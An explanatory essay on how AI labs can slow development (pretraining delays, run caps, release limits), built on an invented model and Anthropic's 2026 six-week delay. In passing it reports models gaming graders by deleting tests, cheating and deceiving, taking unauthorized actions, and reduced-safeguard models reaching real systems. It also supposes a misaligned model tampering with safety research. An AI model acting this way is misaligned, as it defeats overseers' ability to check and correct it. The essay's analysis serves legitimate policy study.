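# What slowing down means in practice inside an AI lab

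## What can an AI lab slow down?

AI labs are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In 2026 both held back some training and some releases, though neither stopped, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Labs take such steps because they fear misuse, where someone uses a model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it. Slowing down may lower these risks or only delay them. The effect depends heavily on what the lab slows, because a lab does many things at once and can slow one while the rest continue at full speed.

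### From plan to customer

The parts are easiest to see by following one model, such as Heron, an invented model that its lab plans in January and hopes to sell in October. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides such a project into stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. The report notes that these stages overlap in practice, as Heron's will.

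Before the main training run, researchers train many small experimental models to find out which design choices are worth repeating at full size. People in the field often call these "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into building AI. Much of the money for research computing goes to these smaller runs. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of that spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai. So if Heron's lab called off the main run, most of its research computers would still be in use. The lab's executives decide how much computing Heron gets, weighing it against the needs of other projects and paying customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026.

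Pretraining comes next. It is the first stage of training proper, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is often the stage that uses the most computing and data. Heron processes a vast amount of text, images and code, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has learned little about how to respond appropriately. The choice of data also matters for safety, because it affects what a model can do and what it tends to do.

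The main new risk at this point is theft. Once Heron's weights exist, anyone who copies them can run the model and train away any safety measures the lab builds into it. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap treats preventing theft and sabotage as a separate task from preventing dangerous use of a model and ensuring that the model does no harm by itself.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It needs less computing than pretraining but much more human labour, although artificially generated data has begun to reduce that labour. In one form of post-training, reinforcement learning (RL), Heron attempts a task such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Much of elicitation, which means drawing out the base model's latent abilities, also happens in post-training. Better prompts, tools and more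 computing at the time of use can draw out these abilities too. The *International AI Safety Report* found that improvements used to come largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but since January 2025 had come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining.

Misbehaviour becomes a practical worry in post-training because Heron now takes actions and graders make mistakes. If deleting a test earns the same score as repairing the program, the model may learn to delete tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that training environments contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour when they allow cheating or can't be solved without it. Executives can hardly inspect every environment, so the people who build and review them make most of the decisions about them, and they make mistakes. At Anthropic, some reviewers dismissed correct warnings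 from an automated monitor, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

The lab tests Heron between rounds of post-training and again at the end. Testing mostly takes time and expert attention. The results inform the decision on release, which according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) presupposes a judgement that the risk is acceptable. Many labs have a safety framework for this decision, a published policy that links levels of dangerous ability to the safeguards they require. Outsiders often take part in the testing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 alongside Anthropic's staff. Testing can itself be hazardous, because testers need a copy of Heron with reduced safeguards to measure what it could do if misused. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models with reduced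 safeguards had gained access to real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment.

Heron's first regular users are the lab's own staff, who use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Internal deployment usually begins weeks or months before any public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that an internal model may have access to the company's private code and be able to launch training runs. Researchers may also work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request.

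Internal use is therefore more dangerous than it might seem, given that it is private. A misaligned Heron, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could undermine safety research or tamper with the training of the next model. A malicious employee could do the same with Heron's help, or steal its weights. Hardly anyone outside the company would see it happen. Delaney and colleagues note that under two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, developers are expected to review their safeguards when they decide to use a model extensively inside the company. Starting such use is therefore at least supposed to be a deliberate decision.

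The lab can also release a model gradually. It might first give Heron to a few chosen partners and later open it to everyone, both in its own apps and through an API, which lets customers' software use a model that stays on the lab's servers. The lab can also set different terms for different users of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

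Once Heron is released, every request uses computing power and earns the lab money. Large numbers of strangers can misuse it, and some of them will get past the safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. The lab's executives have both test results and sales forecasts when they decide whether to release it. Sometimes a government decides instead. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks in 2026.

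### Six levers

A lever is a part of this work that the lab itself can decide to slow, shrink or stop, so export controls don't count. Heron's lab has six levers.

| Lever | What the lab holds back | What goes on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining scale | The next, more capable base model | Experiments, post-training of older models, sales |
| Post-training and elicitation | Abilities latent in a base model that already exists | Pretraining of other models; the risk of theft |
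| Use of a new model in the lab's own research | The help that Heron gives in building its successor | Research by staff and older models |
| Agent autonomy | Long unsupervised tasks and wide permissions | The same model's work under closer supervision |
| Breadth of release | The number and kind of people who can use Heron | Internal use; training of the next model |
| API access | Use by customers' own software, often in bulk | The lab's own apps; internal use |

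Delaying Heron's pretraining holds back more than delaying its post-training, because without pretraining, Heron's abilities don't exist anywhere. Once the lab has pretrained Heron, many of those abilities are already in the weights in raw form, and a thief with a competent team could draw them out even if the lab holds off on post-training.

The lab can limit Heron's autonomy when it works as an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code runner or a browser. The lab might let Heron work for two days with permission to change the company's code, or require it to get approval before every change. The weights are the same in both cases, so limiting autonomy doesn't protect them from theft, but it considerably reduces how far a mistake can go before somebody notices.

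API access overlaps with breadth of release, but a lab could open Heron to everyone in a chat app and still withhold API access. The app keeps Heron inside software that the lab designed. Through an API, customers can build their own agents around the model and collect its answers in bulk. With enough answers, they can train a cheaper model to imitate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this technique, called distillation, as a way for advanced abilities to spread even from models whose weights stay private.

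All six levers depend on staff and computing. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts both among the things a slowdown could act on directly. A lab that moves fifty pretraining researchers to security work has probably slowed its pretraining, even if it never announces a delay to Heron.

### Four ways to slow a lever

The lab can start a training run later. It could move Heron's pretraining from March to the middle of April, for example, and change nothing else about the run. Heron can still go on sale in October if the post-training team uses the extra six weeks to prepare and then finishes sooner.

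The lab can also keep the date and make the training run smaller, giving Heron half the computing it had planned. Other things being equal, this produces a weaker base model, although heavier post-training may make up some of the difference. The lab can reduce other things in the same way, releasing the model to two hundred customers instead of everyone, or letting agents work for an hour instead of two days.

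A lab can also stop a training run and resume it later with little loss, because it saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints, during training. It can also return to a checkpoint from before something went wrong. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. A lab can easily switch off an API because the model never left its servers. If the lab had published Heron's weights for anyone to download, it could not stop people from using the model, because nobody can recall the copies.

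Finally, the lab can add a condition. Staff may use Heron only after the security team has closed certain gaps, or customers may have it only after outside testers have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. The length of the delay isn't fixed, since a lab that has already closed the gaps loses no time, while one that cannot close them is supposed to wait indefinitely. Much depends on who judges whether the lab has met the condition, and on whether the lab can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Waiting until a set date is easier to check, but Heron may be no safer by then.

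### Pacing, pausing and banning

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting all development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wrote that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point in remarks reported in Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), saying that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. Both emphasize meeting safety conditions more than waiting until a set date. The AI Futures Project uses the word more broadly, to mean moderating when AI above a given capability level appears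 in a country or the world, and considers a temporary pause the simplest way to do that.

A full pause temporarily stops improvement of the most advanced models, including those the public never sees. In the AI Futures Project's proposal, one way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing to serve outside customers. Some progress would continue even then, because companies might stockpile training data in advance and engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run. An open letter called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the work of making a model's aims match its developers' intentions. He now wants to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable",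 partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

In a ban, an authority outside the lab forbids a kind of system outright. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in an open letter. The Center for AI Safety put the number of signatories at more than 50,000. The letter allows for lifting the prohibition under certain conditions, so a ban can resemble a very long pause. The main difference is that work resumes after a pause unless somebody objects, whereas a ban stays in place until somebody makes the case for resuming.

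The terms also cause confusion because they can apply to one activity, a whole lab or the whole field. If Heron's lab stops its RL runs for three weeks, it has paused one activity, but the lab as a whole may still be only pacing. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, a series of decisions that put safety before speed where the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between government and industry. The lab employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in the summer of 2026 wanted the field-wide kind, and wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for it, as Fortune reported. A single lab can slow its own work without those tools. Axios called "pacing" the "more anodyne term", which is partly fair, because a company can apply it to almost any delay. A claim to be pacing is hard to assess until the company says what it is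 slowing and whether it has set a date, a size or a condition.

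## When does a delay reduce risk instead of postponing it?

Suppose that Heron's lab has no rivals and moves Heron's release from October to January. Nobody outside the lab can misuse Heron until January, but the world may then be as exposed as it would have been in October.

### Risk by a date and risk at a capability level

Risk by a date is the chance that a disaster happens before a given day. Risk at a capability level is the chance that a disaster follows once a model can do a particular dangerous thing, such as guiding a novice through making a virus, given the model's safeguards at that point. Any real delay lowers risk by a date because it leaves fewer months in which things can go wrong, but only better safeguards lower risk at a capability level.

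Suppose each month of Heron's use carries a 1% chance of catastrophe (an invented figure). The chance of a catastrophe by the end of June is about 9% with an October release and about 6% with a January release. But the risk over Heron's first nine months of use is about 9% either way. The later release only moves the end of those nine months from June to September. If the lab spends the extra time on safeguards that halve the monthly risk, the nine-month risk drops to about 4%.

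Three months without a disaster are worth having, but a lab that says it is reducing risk usually means more than that. A delay can do more only if people can lower the risk at a given capability level. In his November essay, Amodei insists that they can, and rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The risk of losing control, in his view, depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

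### State risks and step risks

Whether waiting is itself dangerous depends on the kind of risk. The EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing two kinds. A state risk comes with being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent in it, which is a reason to get out of that situation soon. For example, the chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. A step risk comes with a transition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. There is therefore no general presumption for or against waiting, and a delay reduces a step risk only if it makes the step safer.

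The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. That label fits the creation of superintelligence better than it fits a lab's ordinary business. If customers can trick a released model into helping with cyberattacks, the danger is a state risk, because each month on the market gives them more time to try. A misaligned model that gets access to the lab's own systems for the first time is closer to a step risk, since it might cause the most harm in its first week of access.

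Waiting before a risky step also prolongs exposure to existing dangers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient who can put off a dangerous operation in the hope of a better surgeon, but might die of the disease first. He describes an earlier model by Binder in which waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves proportionally faster than the background danger accumulates. For example, if each month carries a 0.5% chance of some other catastrophe, another month of work is worth the wait if it raises the chance of a safe launch by 1% in relative terms, but not if it raises it by less than 0.5%.

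### A worked example

Heron's lab expects a dangerous capability in two months and the safeguards for it in three, which would leave a month without adequate protection. The lab therefore delays the model by a month and a half. Whether the delay shortens that gap or only postpones it depends on what the safeguard team needs and what the rest of the lab is doing.

| Case | Capability arrives | Safeguards are ready | Time uncovered |
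|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 2 | Month 3 | 1 month |
| (a) Safeguard work goes on during the delay | Month 3.5 | Month 3 | None |
| (b) Safeguard work needs the new model | Month 3.5 | Month 4.5 | 1 month |
| (c) An existing model reaches the same level anyway | Month 2.1 | Month 3 | 0.9 months |

Some safeguard work can be done without the model. Security engineers can lock down the servers that will hold Heron's weights before those weights exist. If all the safeguard work can be done without the model, the safeguards are ready half a month before Heron is.

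Other work can't start until the model exists. Testers may need Heron itself to find out which requests get past its filters, and the team may then need a month to fix what they find. Delaying the model makes that work start later but doesn't shorten it.

In the last case, the lab holds back one model while other teams keep working. Better post-training and tools bring an older model up to the dangerous level at month 2.1, so the delay gains about three days.

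The same arithmetic fits in one line. Let *C* be the month in which the capability is due, *S* the month in which the safeguards are due, and *d* the length of the delay. Let *k* be the fraction of the delay that safeguard work loses by waiting for the model, and *A* the month in which other work would produce the capability anyway. Then:

uncovered time = max(0, *S* + *kd* − min(*C* + *d*, *A*))

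*k* is the share of the delay that the safeguard team loses, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For most real work, *k* is probably somewhere in between. If *k* is 0.5 and no other model reaches the same point first, Heron's time without safeguard coverage falls from a month to about a week.

A delay can look more effective than it is if it is judged too early. If the safeguard team needs the new model, the delay looks like a complete success at the end of month 3, because nobody has been exposed to anything. By the middle of month 5, the exposure is the same as it would have been without the delay. The table also treats the danger as a state risk, which grows with the length of exposure, so 0.9 months of exposure counts as 10% better than one month. If the danger lies in the step itself, three fewer days of exposure don't reduce the risk, because the lab still takes the step before the safeguards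 are ready.

Something close to case (c) may have happened in 2026, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ran the delay through the group's forecasting model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The same delay can still close the gap for theft of the new model's weights, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist and security staff can use the full six weeks.

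When safeguard work needs the new model, the lab may do better to pause after training it than before. It can keep the finished model away from customers and most staff while researchers study it. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point in the development of superintelligence, because researchers can then test the real system. He assumes that safety progress will be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then gradually slower over a long period. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is a short pause at this stage, and in some it is worth hurrying to reach it. But the windfall is an assumption in his model, and nobody has measured it. Thieves may also target a finished model, even if few people have permission to use it.

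The example assumes that the lab knows when its safeguards will be ready, which is rarely true. If they take five months instead of three, a fixed delay of a month and a half leaves a month and a half without safeguards. A lab that delays until a condition is met can adjust. Bostrom models this too, with safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut that risk by another 20%. Under the best policy, the lab launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. His tests are crude and usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They help only if the people in charge base the launch decision on the results.

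### What would a lab do with the extra time?

Amodei argues for slowing down in 2026 because he thinks labs can now use the extra time to build safeguards. He writes that the question about any slowdown was always what people would do with that time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can examine how these habits arise and try to train them away. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if labs used the time for alignment.

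In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that proposed how to use a delay to reduce risk. Its signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the labs carried on training. During the pause, labs and independent experts would have written shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The signatories also wanted researchers to make existing systems more reliable and easier to interpret, and governments to build up regulators.

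Little of that programme required models that could scheme. An auditing body takes time to set up whether or not there is anything alarming to audit, and Amodei's plan of September 2026 begins with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees. If labs had started on this in 2023, they might have three years' practice by now. He also writes that society needs time for public deliberation about AI, which was just as true in 2023. His argument is much stronger for alignment experiments. Researchers would probably have learned little about agents that conspire to cheat their graders from six months of studying GPT-4, so a pause to study such behaviour would have been case (b). Bostrom's list of ways a pause can backfire also supports Amodei's argument. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful.

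Lab employees have become more specific about how they would use a delay. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reproduces a list by Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the letter of the same name. Thomas wants much better interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), stronger means of controlling models that may be misaligned, and thorough investigations of individual incidents. All three benefit from the newest models. Thomas also wants well-funded independent auditors with plenty of practice and better preparation for biological attacks. People could work on both during any delay.

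The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, points out that the slow pace of human work created gaps between releases, in which researchers could probe a model and other organisations could strengthen their defences. If AI systems take over building their successors, these gaps could shrink from months to days. On this view, a lab would need to slow down deliberately just to keep the time for study that it had in 2023.

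None of this shows how much a year of research would reduce the risk. Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, so getting the risk very low would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the lab to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down. That comparison is fair if researchers cannot foresee any of the danger, but if they can learn about some of it from current models, as Amodei believes,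 slowing down gives the lab more time to stop.

Pessimism about alignment research can be a reason to launch sooner or to wait longer. In Bostrom's model, very slow safety progress usually favours launching sooner, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because the risk soon falls. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Lifland also thinks progress is slow, but concludes that the world should wait much longer. Much of the disagreement is about what would be lost by waiting. Bostrom's calculation covers only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and superintelligence might save many of them. It leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction.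 Lifland's overriding aim is to prevent AI that could end human civilisation until people know how to build it safely.

There is more agreement that extra time helps most when models are close to dangerous levels. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down late does more good because haste is riskier then and smarter AI can help with safety research. It criticises fixed limits on research computing because most of the time they gain comes earlier, at lower capability levels. A lab that waits to slow down needs to recognise when models are near dangerous levels and still have a lead over its competitors. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

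### Overhang

A delay can also make later progress faster. Suppose Heron's lab stops all large training runs for a year, while new chips keep arriving and researchers keep finding more efficient methods in small experiments. The lab can then use all the new chips and methods in a single enormous run. A year's worth of progress might arrive within a few months, and safety researchers would have no intermediate models to learn from. The unused capacity for rapid progress is called overhang.

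In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that overhang produces a jump in capabilities only if two conditions hold. The limit on training must end suddenly or labs must find a way around it, and progress must be able to catch up with where it would have been. A lab that pauses for a year can make up most of that time if capabilities depend mainly on chips and methods that keep accumulating during the pause. If they depend mainly on experience with large training runs, the lab resumes at its old pace and stays a year behind. AI Impacts thinks the answer is somewhere in between but doesn't know where, and it doubts that history offers a good comparison.

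A full catch-up after a delay is unlikely. A very large run goes better if the lab has recently done one a tenth of the size. New models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and speed up research, all of which help a lab build its next models. But a lab that pauses only its largest runs keeps many of these advantages, including the income from its existing models.

AI Impacts considers it far too strong to say that slowing AI is bad because it creates overhang. Making computing more expensive, for instance, slows progress without building up a stock of unused chips. A delay of a few weeks can't build up much of a stock either, but it may change the model. If Heron's lab adds the methods it discovers during the delay, Heron will be more capable than planned, and the safeguards the team designed for the original version may not be enough.

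A lab can limit the jump by lifting its restriction in stages. It might train a model at half the planned size, study it, and go further only if the safeguards hold. AI Impacts similarly prefers safety tests or a gradually rising cap on training to a cap that simply expires.

If a lab delays only its releases, it keeps learning from its training runs and improving its internal models, while hospitals, software companies and regulators get no practice with those models. When releases resume, these organizations may have to adapt to several generations of progress at once.

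## What does delaying or shrinking a pretraining run achieve?

Pretraining is the easiest of the six levers to see. A large run has a start date and a budget, and it ties up a vast number of chips for months, so a lab that delays one can say what it delayed and for how long. Giving agents less freedom is much harder to measure.

People measure the size of a run in operations, the individual additions and multiplications the chips perform. The most common figure is 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act for treating a model as one of the most advanced. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of its top speed. At that rate, a lab with 25,000 H100s would need nearly four months to reach 10²⁶.

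If Heron's lab starts the run six weeks late, the base model and its weights also appear about six weeks late, but dangerous abilities may be delayed much less.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei wrote that the decision was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Any extension therefore depends on Anthropic's own judgment of its progress.

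During the delay, customers keep the current Claude models and researchers continue smaller-scale experiments. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Those teams advance capabilities, so the transfer itself slows capabilities work.

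Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The timing was also awkward. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had made its stock market debut only eleven days earlier, after raising $81 billion, and had to tell its new shareholders that the next model would be late.

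In the comments on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Jacob Young replied that after such a public statement, someone inside would expose a fake pause.

Four days later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, released the company's record of pretraining results since 2023. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, picked out three unreleased models in the charts, from August, September and November. The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally. It scores 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, while Fable 5.2, the company's best released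 model, scores 179.4.

Anthropic therefore already had a much stronger model when it put off the next run, which is roughly what Archimedes suspected. The delay may still have mattered. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that the November model may owe its strength to better methods, and that the postponed run is for a bigger model, at about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. If so, Anthropic did hold back a large increase in size. But the November model's weights already exist, so delaying the next run doesn't protect them from theft; only the security work Anthropic does in the meantime can.

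### Methods improve while the run waits

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same capability takes less computing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques as algorithmic progress, as well as better algorithms. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably fewer. These operation counts include post-training, as backslashN points out. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶.

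Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 600 chips this year would take 100 next year. Over six weeks the gain is

6^(6/52) ≈ 1.23

so a run of equal size that starts six weeks late begins with methods about 23% more efficient. Heron's lab could use this in two ways. It could run the full training and get the model that a run 23% larger would have produced under the old methods. Or it could aim for the original Heron and finish early. A run planned for twelve weeks would then take just under ten, and a model that started six weeks late would be less than four weeks late at the end.

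The 23% estimate assumes that researchers keep finding improvements at the usual rate and can put them into a large run at short notice. Neither is quite true of Anthropic's delay, because the company has taken more than 100 people off capability work, and a method that looks good in a small experiment still needs testing before researchers use it in a large run. So 23% is probably a little high for those six weeks, if sixfold a year is the right rate.

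That rate is disputed. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a figure ten times as high, which would make the January run 60% more efficient. A critic objects that the post includes models like Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computing. Such models are easy to match with far less computing. The sixfold figure looks like the better guide for a lab already at the frontier, which can't gain by catching up to other labs' inefficient models.

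The delay also looks small when measured in capability. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models' scores rose 4.7 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August.

Six weeks may now bring more progress than the long-run trend suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that pace, six weeks would add about 3 points, with a range of 2 to 5. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses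 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The delay holds back less than even 1.6 points, because that is how much growth would be lost if all progress stopped for six weeks, and Anthropic put off only one run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index's growth nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when labs began to concentrate on RL and on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A good part of the recent growth therefore seems to come from training that labs can continue on the base models they already have.

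### Why the forecast is only two or three days

The AI Futures Project's estimate, a median of two to three days, comes from a model of how AI research speeds itself up. The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so doubling either has the same effect. The forecasters then ask how much effective compute it would take to build an Automated Coder, which they define as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

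In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate that point. They used to rely on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, but now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the excess speed is 0.5. They estimate how long this excess takes to double and extend the trend until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. As AI takes over more of the research, methods improve faster and produce better AI, which speeds up research further.

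METR's estimate sharply changed the forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

A late pretraining run hardly disturbs this process. The lab mainly loses a few weeks of help from a somewhat better model. For example, research that runs 6% slower for six weeks falls two and a half days behind. Gould and Bostock (2026) point to the same mechanism in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which uses the group's model to study a rule about waiting before using new models in research. During the wait, work continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

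The estimate is uncertain because it relies on METR's evidence, which is itself uncertain, and because a forecast of unprecedented research can easily be wrong by a factor of several. But even if the true figure were five times as high, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only about two weeks. Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days can both be right, because Amodei is measuring the distance between competitors, while Lifland is estimating the effect on when AI becomes dangerous.

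Anthropic's defenders reasonably reply that postponing capabilities was never the main purpose. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the company is also moving researchers to safety and improving the security of its weights. In the Heron example, the delay barely changes when the dangerous capability arrives, but the extra safety staff can get the safeguards ready sooner, which shortens the time without protection just as a longer delay would.

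How much it helps to move pretraining staff to alignment depends on how long they stay. A hundred people working for six weeks do about 12 years of work between them, which is useful but small for a problem as hard as alignment. If they stay for a year, they do a hundred years of work, and the transfer matters far more than the delay that came with it. Anthropic could have moved them without delaying anything, but a lab can more easily spare its pretraining staff when it has no large run to look after. The alignment researchers can also start by studying the unreleased November model instead of waiting for the next one.

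### Making the run smaller

If a lab starts on time but caps the number of operations, its base models stay weaker than planned until better methods make up the difference. That takes

years to catch up = log(planned size ÷ capped size) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

| Size of the run compared with the plan | If methods improve sixfold a year | If methods improve sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
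| Four-fifths | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Half | 20 weeks | 9 weeks |
| One-tenth | 67 weeks | 29 weeks |

By this measure, halving Heron's run holds back as much as starting it 20 weeks late, and Anthropic's six weeks hold back about as much as cutting a run by a fifth. A smaller run also gives the lab a model to sell and its safety researchers one to study, which matters when safeguard work can't begin without a new model. But new weights exist from the start, so a cap helps a lab worried about theft less than a delay does.

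The table probably understates the effect of tight caps. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small runs but a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab under a low cap never gets the full benefit of such methods and may not discover them. A lab capped at 10²⁶ operations would lose much less, given what Anthropic has achieved with runs smaller than that.

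A fixed cap on the size of a training run restricts a lab less each year as methods improve. Kaplan expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it doesn't limit the speed of its own research. He still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, artificial training data and RL. A cap on run size doesn't limit the number of smaller runs, so researchers can keep looking for methods that make the cap less restrictive.

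The cap also has to specify what counts as a run. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic return to existing base models and pretrain them further. Suppose Heron's lab spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a model in March and another 8 × 10²⁵ on the same model in September. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, both sessions are allowed if they count as separate runs, but together they exceed the cap if they count as one run of 1.6 × 10²⁶.

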